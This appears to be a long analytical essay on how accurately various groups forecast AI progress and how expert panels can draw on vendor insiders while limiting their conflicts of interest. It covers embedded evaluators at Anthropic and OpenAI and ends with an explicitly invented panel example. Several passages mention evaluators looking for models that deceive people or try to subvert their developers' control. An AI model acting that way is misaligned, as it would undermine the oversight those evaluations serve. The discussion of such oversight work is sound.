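If each figure is the probability of progress at least that fast, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50%, because half of all outcomes should beat the forecaster's median. On four unrelated questions, such a forecaster would average 24.6% or less about one time in 25, and 9.7% or less about one time in a thousand. But these questions were related, because better language models raised all four results. If the results had been perfectly correlated, an average of 9.7% or less would occur about one time in ten. The superforecasters may therefore have made a single mistake that affected all four forecasts.

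The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in other technologies, but there their optimism made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

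The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The first rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, so we can learn little about AI from its success.

Taking the median of all 169 people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which would put the median ahead of roughly 84% of the individuals. Even so, the median was only about as accurate as a trend line extended from past data.

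The tournament compares experts in a field with people who are good at forecasting in general. It doesn't show that working for a vendor helps, because someone can know about AI without working for an AI company.

### LEAP's forecasts and what happened

There appears to be no accuracy report for LEAP as a whole yet. The institute or a panelist has discussed each of the questions below, often because the forecasts turned out badly, so they probably make the panel look worse than the full set of questions would.

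| Question | Median expert | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest task at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

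The clearest miss was on FrontierMath. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, according to Murphy and colleagues, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025.

Specialists in the benchmark could also have underestimated progress. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put about a fifth of the problems beyond the models of the time. It made no forecast about later models, but these solved most of that fifth within a year. Some LEAP panelists had pointed to Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems, where models then solved fewer than 10%. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that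 AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once by 12 September 2026.

The programming result is weaker evidence. A reader noted in a comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's post that the hard set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The question also counts the highest score any model reaches, so one lucky run is enough to settle it. By the end of 2025, however, the best score had risen to 53%, according to Todd, or eight problems out of 15 if the set was the same size.

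The panel's forecast of task lengths was out of date almost immediately. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. Panelists expected that to roughly double, to 3.4 hours, by the end of the year, but it doubled before the survey closed. In October, Todd thought models were on track to reach about six hours by the end of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, and extending the May figure at that rate gives about 14 hours. METR has changed its tasks since May, so the 14 hours is only a rough guide, but both estimates are far above the panel's forecast.

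The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success sooner than experts did. The superforecasters' median year was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

The Millennium forecasts also look too low. AI researchers did far worse than LEAP. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind. The solution wasn't just luck, because in October OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of further results from an internal model.

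In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Hassabis's remark about Google DeepMind's progress influenced his forecast most. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating, and he thinks he gave the remark more weight than most panelists did. But he put 2027 close to zero because of the two-year wait before a prize.

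The wait for the mathematicians' institute to accept the solution may make some poor predictions score well. Todd calls a personal forecast of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off", yet if the question resolves no, its Brier score will be 0.005, which is nearly perfect. For 2030, if the institute accepts the solution in time, the median forecast of 20% will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. If it doesn't, they will score 0.04 and 0.16. The prize for the only Millennium problem that people have solved came more than seven years after publication, and a delay that long would run to 2033.

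Forecasts of slow progress were right about some things. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

### Outsiders who expected fast progress

Some outsiders expected fast progress. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year's AI progress, and 421 people answered. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. About three-quarters of the respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes them as mostly junior.

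| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

They were also almost exactly right on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems on which human experts score 1. The median forecast was 1.1, and the best model scored 1.13.

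A vendor's claim may have helped make the FrontierMath forecast accurate. Soon after the survey opened, its organizers raised the starting score from 2% to 24% because OpenAI had announced o3. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored only about 10%. The announcement was a poor guide to the released model's performance but still useful for predicting progress, since models did far better than the o3 result by the end of the year.

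On Cybench, respondents made the opposite mistake. Many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a security test because the scores would attract scrutiny, so they forecast a lower published result. But the risk of scrutiny did not affect what the companies published.

The largest error was in forecasting revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

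In three more questions, respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. Their median estimates were 60%, 65% and 30%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Their average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as if they had answered 50% each time.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the survey than people who expected them later. They did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance.

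In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), a smaller crowd of 15 forecasters gave a median forecast of 65.7%, which was 25 percentage points too high.

"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its measurable predictions for 2025 and put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At that pace, a year's worth of the scenario takes 16 months.

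The grade depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Averaging over categories gives between 58% and 66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Some predictions were too high and others too low. The scenario predicted a SWE-bench score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5%, but it slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion. It also predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion.

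AI 2027 looks much less accurate when measured against real work. Naam compared the task lengths it implies with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and calculated that they were 111 and 114 times too long. Most other comparisons in this section use benchmarks, where progress has been fastest and measurement easiest.

### What company leaders predicted

In an October 2026 review covering 18 months, Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

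This is the strongest evidence against leaving vendors out, but Todd chose which of the leaders' statements to score. Todd's own record is easier to judge, because LEAP fixed the questions beforehand. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range Todd gave. The other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

A different choice of statements gives a much worse picture of the leaders. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) keeps a record of what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders:

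- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Sam Altman of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Elon Musk, who runs xAI, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025

The fourth was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Five cases chosen because they attracted attention prove very little. Even if they were a random sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 72%.

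Todd and the Ledger can also reach opposite verdicts on the same prediction, because the Ledger counts a missed deadline as a failure and Todd's rule allows for delay. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its products. Amodei's prediction was wrong by the Ledger's standard, but by Todd's it was right and roughly a year too early, at least for Anthropic, though the evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

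Allowing for delay makes sense only if the predicted event eventually happens. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, treats this as the same forecast with a new date. If so, the predicted wait fell from 20 months to 16 over the 28 months between the two forecasts. Marcus is a long-standing critic of the AI companies, and his own record is mixed. When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", but Schmidt turned out to be right.

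The leaders' most important forecasts haven't resolved yet. Murphy and colleagues found that the leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most of the panel expected.

### Why the optimists came closer

Insiders may know more than outsiders. Company leaders see models months before anyone else, and some of their forecasts are really plans. Hassabis, for example, was describing work his company had under way. A vendor can also decide how much to spend on reaching a milestone, as OpenAI did when it put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

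If inside knowledge were the main reason, however, AI companies' employees should have given higher and more accurate forecasts on LEAP. They gave much the same forecasts as everyone else, so they presumably made much the same mistakes. Few of them worked at the leading companies, though, so this doesn't rule out an advantage for people there. The AI Digest's readers also came close on most benchmarks without seeing unreleased models.

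Taking recent trends seriously seems to have helped more. Cotra, who finished third in the AI Digest survey, says she started her 2026 forecast from the trend in METR's task lengths since 2019, which pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. Todd also hedged between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and says the faster one was right. Both were outsiders to the companies, and both would have done better by extending the latest data, though nobody could be sure in early 2025 which period's data to extend.

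Luck is harder to rule out. Someone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate whenever progress is fast, and nearly all the evidence comes from one fast period. The misses on FrontierMath, programming and task lengths are not three independent tests, for the same reason that the tournament's four questions weren't. When progress is slow, technological optimists forecast badly, as the climate forecasts and Hinton's and Musk's missed deadlines show.

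However, outsiders have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. They did so in 2022, in 2025, and in the spring of 2026, after several of their earlier errors had become public. If they had fully learned from those errors, they should have overestimated progress about as often. Sarma and colleagues likewise describe a consistent shift toward earlier dates in surveys of AI researchers. But the median in the 2012–13 survey was 2040, earlier than the 2047 that researchers gave in 2023, and the people and questions changed between surveys.

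Cotra's revision shows how a forecaster can overreact to having been too slow. In March 2026 she raised her guess for the end of the year from 24 hours to more than 100. According to Faisal's account of METR's November update, the best models had reached about a working week. If that means 40 hours, her first forecast was too low, but doubling every 3.6 months would bring them to only about 50 hours by the end of December, half of her second forecast.

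The leaders may also look good because people mostly remember the forecasts that came true. Executives often talk about the future, and few of their remarks have fixed rules for judging whether they came true. Suppose five executives each name a different year from 2026 to 2030 for the same breakthrough. If it comes in any of those years, one of them will have named the right year, even if all five were guessing. Schmidt's forecast about mathematics stands out today because it came true.

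Selecting which predictions to count can also make the leaders look bad, as the Ledger does by choosing attention-grabbing ones. Selection can't explain the outsiders' record, because LEAP and the tournament set their questions before anyone knew the answers. The evidence that outsiders' forecasts were too slow is therefore much stronger than the evidence that leaders were nearly right. To test the leaders fairly, someone would have to list all their dated predictions now and score every one later. The statements that Murphy and colleagues collected in 2025 would be a good start.

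### When a slanted source is the better guide

An insider with a bias can still be more accurate than an outsider without one. Suppose a source forecasts the dates of many milestones. Its bias *b* is its average error, and the variance *v* measures how widely its errors scatter around that average. Each error is then *b* plus a deviation, and the deviations average zero. When the errors are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

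mean squared error = *b*² + *v*

For example, an insider's forecast dates might be 9 months too early on average, with a standard deviation of 6 months, while a neutral outsider's might have no bias but a standard deviation of 18 months. The insider's mean squared error is then 81 + 36, or 117, and the outsider's is 324, which correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 18 months. The insider is more accurate until the bias reaches √(324 − 36), or about 17 months.

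Pooling many outsiders' forecasts reduces the scatter but does not reduce a bias they share. The table also includes a panel whose pooled dates are on average a year too late, with a standard deviation of 8 months.

| Source | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error | Typical error after subtracting the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 9 months early | 6 months | 10.8 months | 6 months |
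| Neutral outsider | None | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Slow panel | 12 months late | 8 months | 14.4 months | 8 months |

If a forecaster's bias is known and stable, a reader can correct for it and still use the forecaster's knowledge. This applies to a panel that always underestimates the pace of progress and to an executive who always overestimates it. On these numbers, the corrected panel is more accurate than the uncorrected insider.

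Readers usually have to estimate the bias from a few past errors. Using *n* unrelated errors adds *v*/*n* to the mean squared error of the corrected forecast. For the insider with four past forecasts, that raises the corrected error only from 6 months to 6.7. But four errors can be too few to justify a correction. On the AI Digest's four percentage scores, the median forecasts were too low by 6.6 points on average, with a standard error of about 6 points, so there is no good reason to add 6.6 points to the next forecast.

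Correcting for a past bias can also make forecasts worse if the bias changes. Suppose the panel's forecasts were a year late only because AI progress was unusually fast in that period, and its next forecasts have no bias. Subtracting 12 months would then make them a year too early on average and raise their typical error from 8 months to 14.4. Some of the 2022 tournament's questions resolve in 2030 and will help show whether outsiders still underestimate the speed of progress. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

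Averaging the insider's date with the panel's avoids having to estimate either bias. The insider's date is 9 months early and the panel's is 12 months late, so the average is 1.5 months late. If their other errors are unrelated, the average has a typical error of 5.2 months, smaller than that of either source alone even after correcting for bias. Averaging works this well only when the two biases run in opposite directions, which Todd's review suggests they recently have.

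Todd's rule, which multiplies a leader's predicted wait by between one and three, can also be tried on the date of AGI. In January 2025 Amodei predicted 2026 or 2027, a wait of up to three years, and tripling that wait gives the end of 2033. LEAP's median expert gave only a 25% chance that the panel would agree by 2039 that AGI exists, assuming it ever agrees. The definitions differ, and a rule drawn from 18 months of statements may not hold for a nine-year wait. Still, correcting for the leaders' recent optimism closes only part of the gap, so either the panel still greatly underestimates the pace of progress or the leaders are further off about AGI than they have been about the next model.

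## How panels get inside knowledge while limiting inside interests

The people who know most about unreleased AI models either work for vendors or rely on them for access. A panel that wants their knowledge has to decide how much say to give these experts. Panels in medicine and public health have long faced the same choice, and they mostly use four rules, sometimes in combination.

### Exclusion, disclosure, recusal and advice without a vote

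| Rule | How it works | Bias it removes | Knowledge it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | People with a stake can't join | Their votes and their influence in discussion | Whatever they know and haven't published |
| Disclosure | Members declare their stakes and take part fully | None, unless readers discount correctly | None |
| Recusal | Members step aside from questions that touch their stake | Their votes on those questions | Their judgement where they often know most |
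| Advice without a vote | People with a stake speak but don't vote or write the conclusions | Their votes, but not their influence in discussion | Only their own estimates |

Exclusion, which Q16 plans to use, is easy to enforce because organizers can usually find out who employs someone. Disclosure keeps all the knowledge, but readers must decide how much to discount the judgments of experts with a stake, which the volunteers in the coin-jar experiment did badly.

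Recusal suits narrow questions. When a panel judges whether Google's best model beats OpenAI's, a Google engineer can step aside and the panel loses one opinion. But staff from every vendor have a stake in how fast AI as a whole is judged to be advancing, so recusal on that question would exclude them all.

The best-known example of advice without a vote is the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. Its working groups decide whether substances such as processed meat can cause cancer. The members who write the review and vote on the result must have no conflict of interest. Someone who has a conflict but also essential knowledge can attend as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists join the discussion but can't draft text about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. Companies can send observers. The agency publishes the participants'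 names before the meeting.

The rule doesn't always settle arguments about influence. In 2015 a working group classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Its invited specialist worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, and later became a paid expert for lawyers suing Monsanto, which sold the weedkiller. Critics said the specialist had influenced the result anyway. The agency replied that the specialist had taken no part in the evaluation.

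An insider can influence a panel more by speaking than by voting. On a panel of twenty outsiders and one insider, the insider's answer counts for 1/21 of the mean, or about 5%. Suppose the insider has no vote but persuades each outsider to move a quarter of the way toward the insider's number. The mean then also moves a quarter of the way, about five times as far as the insider's vote would have moved it. A panel that lets insiders speak but not vote should therefore collect private estimates before the insider speaks, so that the organizers can measure how much the insider sways the panel.

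IARC also relies on studies that anyone can read, so a specialist can help interpret the evidence but can't add secret data to it. An AI panel that copied this would avoid many unverifiable claims but would learn almost nothing about unreleased models.

### Four bodies that assess AI

Several international bodies already ask experts to assess AI, though none of the four below exists mainly to collect probabilities.

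| Body | Who takes part | Who runs it | Main evidence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | The UK government hosts the secretariat | Published research | A regular review of AI's capabilities and risks |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | The United Nations | Existing research | A yearly summary for governments |
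| OECD AI capability indicators | More than 50 experts, including computer scientists and psychologists | The OECD, which its member countries fund | Test results and expert judgement | Ratings of AI on nine human abilities |
| AI Safety Index | A small panel of reviewers | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | Public documents and a company survey | Grades for companies' safety practices |

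The *International AI Safety Report* uses a rule similar to IARC's. AI companies have commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report says. The report summarizes the evidence in words, which makes it hard to judge later whether it was too optimistic or too cautious.

The UN panel relies on disclosure. The General Assembly resolution that created it in August 2025 requires members to declare conflicts of interest and allows at most two from the same country or the same employer, but doesn't bar people who work for AI companies. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Governments also have a stake in the panel's conclusions, since a finding that AI is dangerous would strengthen the case for international rules that some of them oppose.

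Of the four, the OECD's indicators come closest to tracking capability. Each has five levels, and the fifth is roughly human performance. The first public version appeared in June 2025 and described systems from late 2024. A delay of about seven months is reasonable for a careful review, but at the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of tasks models can complete would almost quadruple in that time.

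The Future of Life Institute chooses reviewers without conflicts of interest for its safety index, and its staff gather the evidence that the reviewers grade. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies scored above a C+. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it has a stake in low grades even if its reviewers don't. The grades also don't show how capable a model is, because a company with excellent safety practices could sell a weak one.

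### The panel that would have declared AGI

One expert panel was to have ruled on an AI company's capabilities with a great deal of money at stake. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. Under the previous arrangement, OpenAI's own board decided whether the company had reached AGI.

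OpenAI stood to gain if the panel said yes and Microsoft if it said no. Milgrom and Roberts's work suggests that a panel benefits from such a conflict. But the announcement didn't say who would choose the panelists or which definition of AGI they would use, and those choices could easily have decided the outcome.

The clause lost its main effect in April 2026, when the two companies revised their agreement. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a cap, and a ruling that AGI had arrived would no longer end them early. The panel apparently never met.

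A panel on AI progress could still borrow the idea of opposed interests. When a vendor claims to be ahead of its rivals, the panel could invite those rivals to comment in writing.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause serious harm inside the company long before the public can use it. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone can't show.

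Access began to widen early in 2026 with the four-company exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Its stated aim was to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. Anthropic says it withholds the design information because METR also works with other companies and could leak it by accident. The six are walled off from the rest of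 METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic divides its arrangements with evaluators into three levels:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What a narrow investigation needs, as Anthropic judges it | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | Broader | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| 3 (METR) | Employee-like | Same as level 2 |

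METR can publish without permission and say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But Anthropic has the final say on which information falls into the redaction categories, so readers have to hope that METR would object if Anthropic applied them too broadly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) offers a precedent, as it publicly judged whether five of Anthropic's redactions were appropriate.

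METR's best-known result from inside Anthropic is its assessment of how fast the company's research was speeding up. METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. This went beyond the categories announced in October, perhaps because the work had begun in August. Readers know that most of the strongest evidence is missing because METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected the findings.

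OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The details differ a lot between the four. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Mowshowitz quotes the main conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say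 so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December to review the company's own tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people. Transluce says its access is not employee-like. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report which ones OpenAI turns down. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about such models.

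METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had said the company would give outside researchers employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz also thinks it falls short, but welcomes the choice of assessors.

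A panel won't learn very much from this about how capable the best internal models are. Most of the assessments concern whether models are safe and whether companies would notice if they weren't. Transluce's pilot bans publishing results about internal-only models, which are the results someone tracking capability would want. METR's work at Anthropic is the most promising exception, because it has already produced an estimate of the pace of progress.

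### What a veto does to the published record

Earlier reviews gave the companies more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication review.

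In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities rather than to the company's safeguards. It also doubted that the methods in Anthropic's report would reliably have detected a higher risk. These criticisms suggest that METR was not simply trying to please its host.

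Still, readers see only the reviews that the company doesn't veto. Suppose 30% of an evaluator's reviews are unfavorable and the company blocks half of those. For every 100 reviews, the public sees 70 favorable ones and 15 unfavorable ones, so only about 18% of the published reviews are unfavorable. Readers can't tell that any are missing unless the evaluator announces each review when it starts, which lets them count the 15 that never appeared. Evaluators might also soften a review to avoid a veto, which readers couldn't detect by counting.

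### Whether access creates a new stake

An assessor who takes no money from a company can still lose access by displeasing it. METR accepted no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research, but it can't do such work unless companies give it access.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but unlike those banks, Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and can end it.

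Revocable access is the more serious concern, because METR can't fix it by changing staff or moving offices. Suppose access to a company is worth $2 million a year to an assessor, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing it from 5% to 15%. Publishing the report would then cost the assessor $200,000 on average. Working with several companies reduces the damage any one of them can do, but not if they all prefer assessors with a reputation for leniency.

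It is less obvious which way this stake would push an estimate of AI progress, because what a host company wants people to believe depends on its audience. Assessors also gain attention and donations when people think AI is advancing dangerously fast, which could push their estimates upward.

Some of the other relationships are commercial. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But it reportedly pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the area over five years. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it has an obvious reason to keep a partner happy. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source of funding exists yet. It is discussing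 pilots with METR and other non-profits in which the evaluators would use their own funds.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but the possibility of a future sale also gives Goodfire a financial interest.

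*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and people to wait before moving between AI companies and auditors. It also proposes standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would all benefit from more auditing, but that doesn't make the safeguards less sensible.

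Safeguards could go further, as in the Gujarat experiment, where auditors were assigned at random and paid centrally. AI companies still choose their own assessors, and OpenAI also approves the individuals Transluce sends. Random assignment would be hard with so few qualified groups, but a pooled fund with long contracts would remove much of the pressure on assessors to please the companies.

Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much they take on trust. Level 1 is what they consider the best of current practice, and at level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They say levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. For now, even a completely independent assessor has to take some of what the company provides on trust.

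Readers can check assessors who publish their evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside scientists should be able to read a report and form their own view, relying on the evaluators' honesty but not on their judgement. This would make it easier to tell which evaluators are competent and harder for companies to get away with using friendly ones. Cotra works at METR and admits that METR's own report on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, left out the prompts and code behind the analysis. Redactions prevent readers from checking the evidence where checking matters most. A panel should therefore give more weight to an assessor's published measurements than to its conclusions from evidence nobody else can see.

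### An invented quarterly assessment

A panel can combine several of these rules so that vendors supply information and readers can see its effect. This example is invented, including the vendor, Larkfield, and all the numbers.

Seven panelists with no ties to vendors must estimate the probability that a model on sale to the public will complete at least 60% of 200 bookkeeping tasks by 30 June. An outside tester keeps the tasks secret and will run the test. The assessment takes two weeks.

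1. The organizers publish the question, the pooling rule (the median) and the discount they will recommend for vendors' claims.
2. Larkfield writes down how its unreleased model did on similar tasks and lodges the file with a notary. It can't change the claim after seeing the panel's estimates.
3. The panelists privately give their first estimates, with reasons. None of them knows what Larkfield has claimed.
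4. The notary opens the file and the organizers publish the claim at once, so that no panelist holds a secret that could affect a share price. Larkfield reports a success rate of 72%.
5. The panelists privately revise their estimates. They haven't yet seen one another's answers, so they can't simply drift toward the majority.
6. The organizers publish both rounds, with the panelists' reasons but not their names.

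In this case, the organizers express the discount as a likelihood ratio. They judge that Larkfield would claim a score of 60% or more with probability 0.90 if a model is going to pass by the deadline, and 0.45 if none is. The ratio is 0.90/0.45, or 2, so a panelist who follows the recommendation doubles their odds that a model will pass. Panelists can depart from the recommendation if they explain why.

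| Panelist | First estimate | If the panelist doubles the odds | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| G | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

After Larkfield's claim, the panel raised its estimate from 25% to 45%, 5 points higher than the recommended discount would have put it. Panelist F's estimate changed the most, and readers can check whether F's reasons include anything beyond Larkfield's word. Some of the change may come from the panelists reconsidering the question. A larger panel could measure that effect by asking a random half of its members to revise their estimates before anyone opens the file.

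If Larkfield had agreed to take part and then submitted nothing, the same judgements would imply a ratio of 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18, and the median would fall to roughly 6%. Silence from a vendor that never takes part would be much weaker evidence.

An assessor already working inside Larkfield could act as a non-voting specialist. The organizers might ask the assessor only whether the claim fairly describes the company's records, and announce beforehand that a yes would raise the ratio from 2 to 5. A yes would then raise the recommended estimate from 40% to 63%. Whether the assessor could answer depends on their contract. METR's terms at Anthropic might allow it, but Transluce's at OpenAI would not if the model was for internal use only.

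After 30 June, the organizers can score each version of the forecast.

| Forecast | Brier score if a model passes | Brier score if none does |
|---|---|---|
| First median, 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Recommended discount, 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Revised median, 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The panel needs a series of results, not just one, to judge whether listening to Larkfield was a good idea. If it started at 25% on 20 similar questions, a vendor made a claim like Larkfield's on each, and the ratio of 2 was right, a model should pass on about 8 of them. If a model passed on 14, the right ratio would have been about 7, and the panel should discount such claims much less. At one claim a quarter, collecting 20 results would take five years. The organizers would do better to put several questions to several vendors each time, even if that means treating all the vendors as equally reliable at first.
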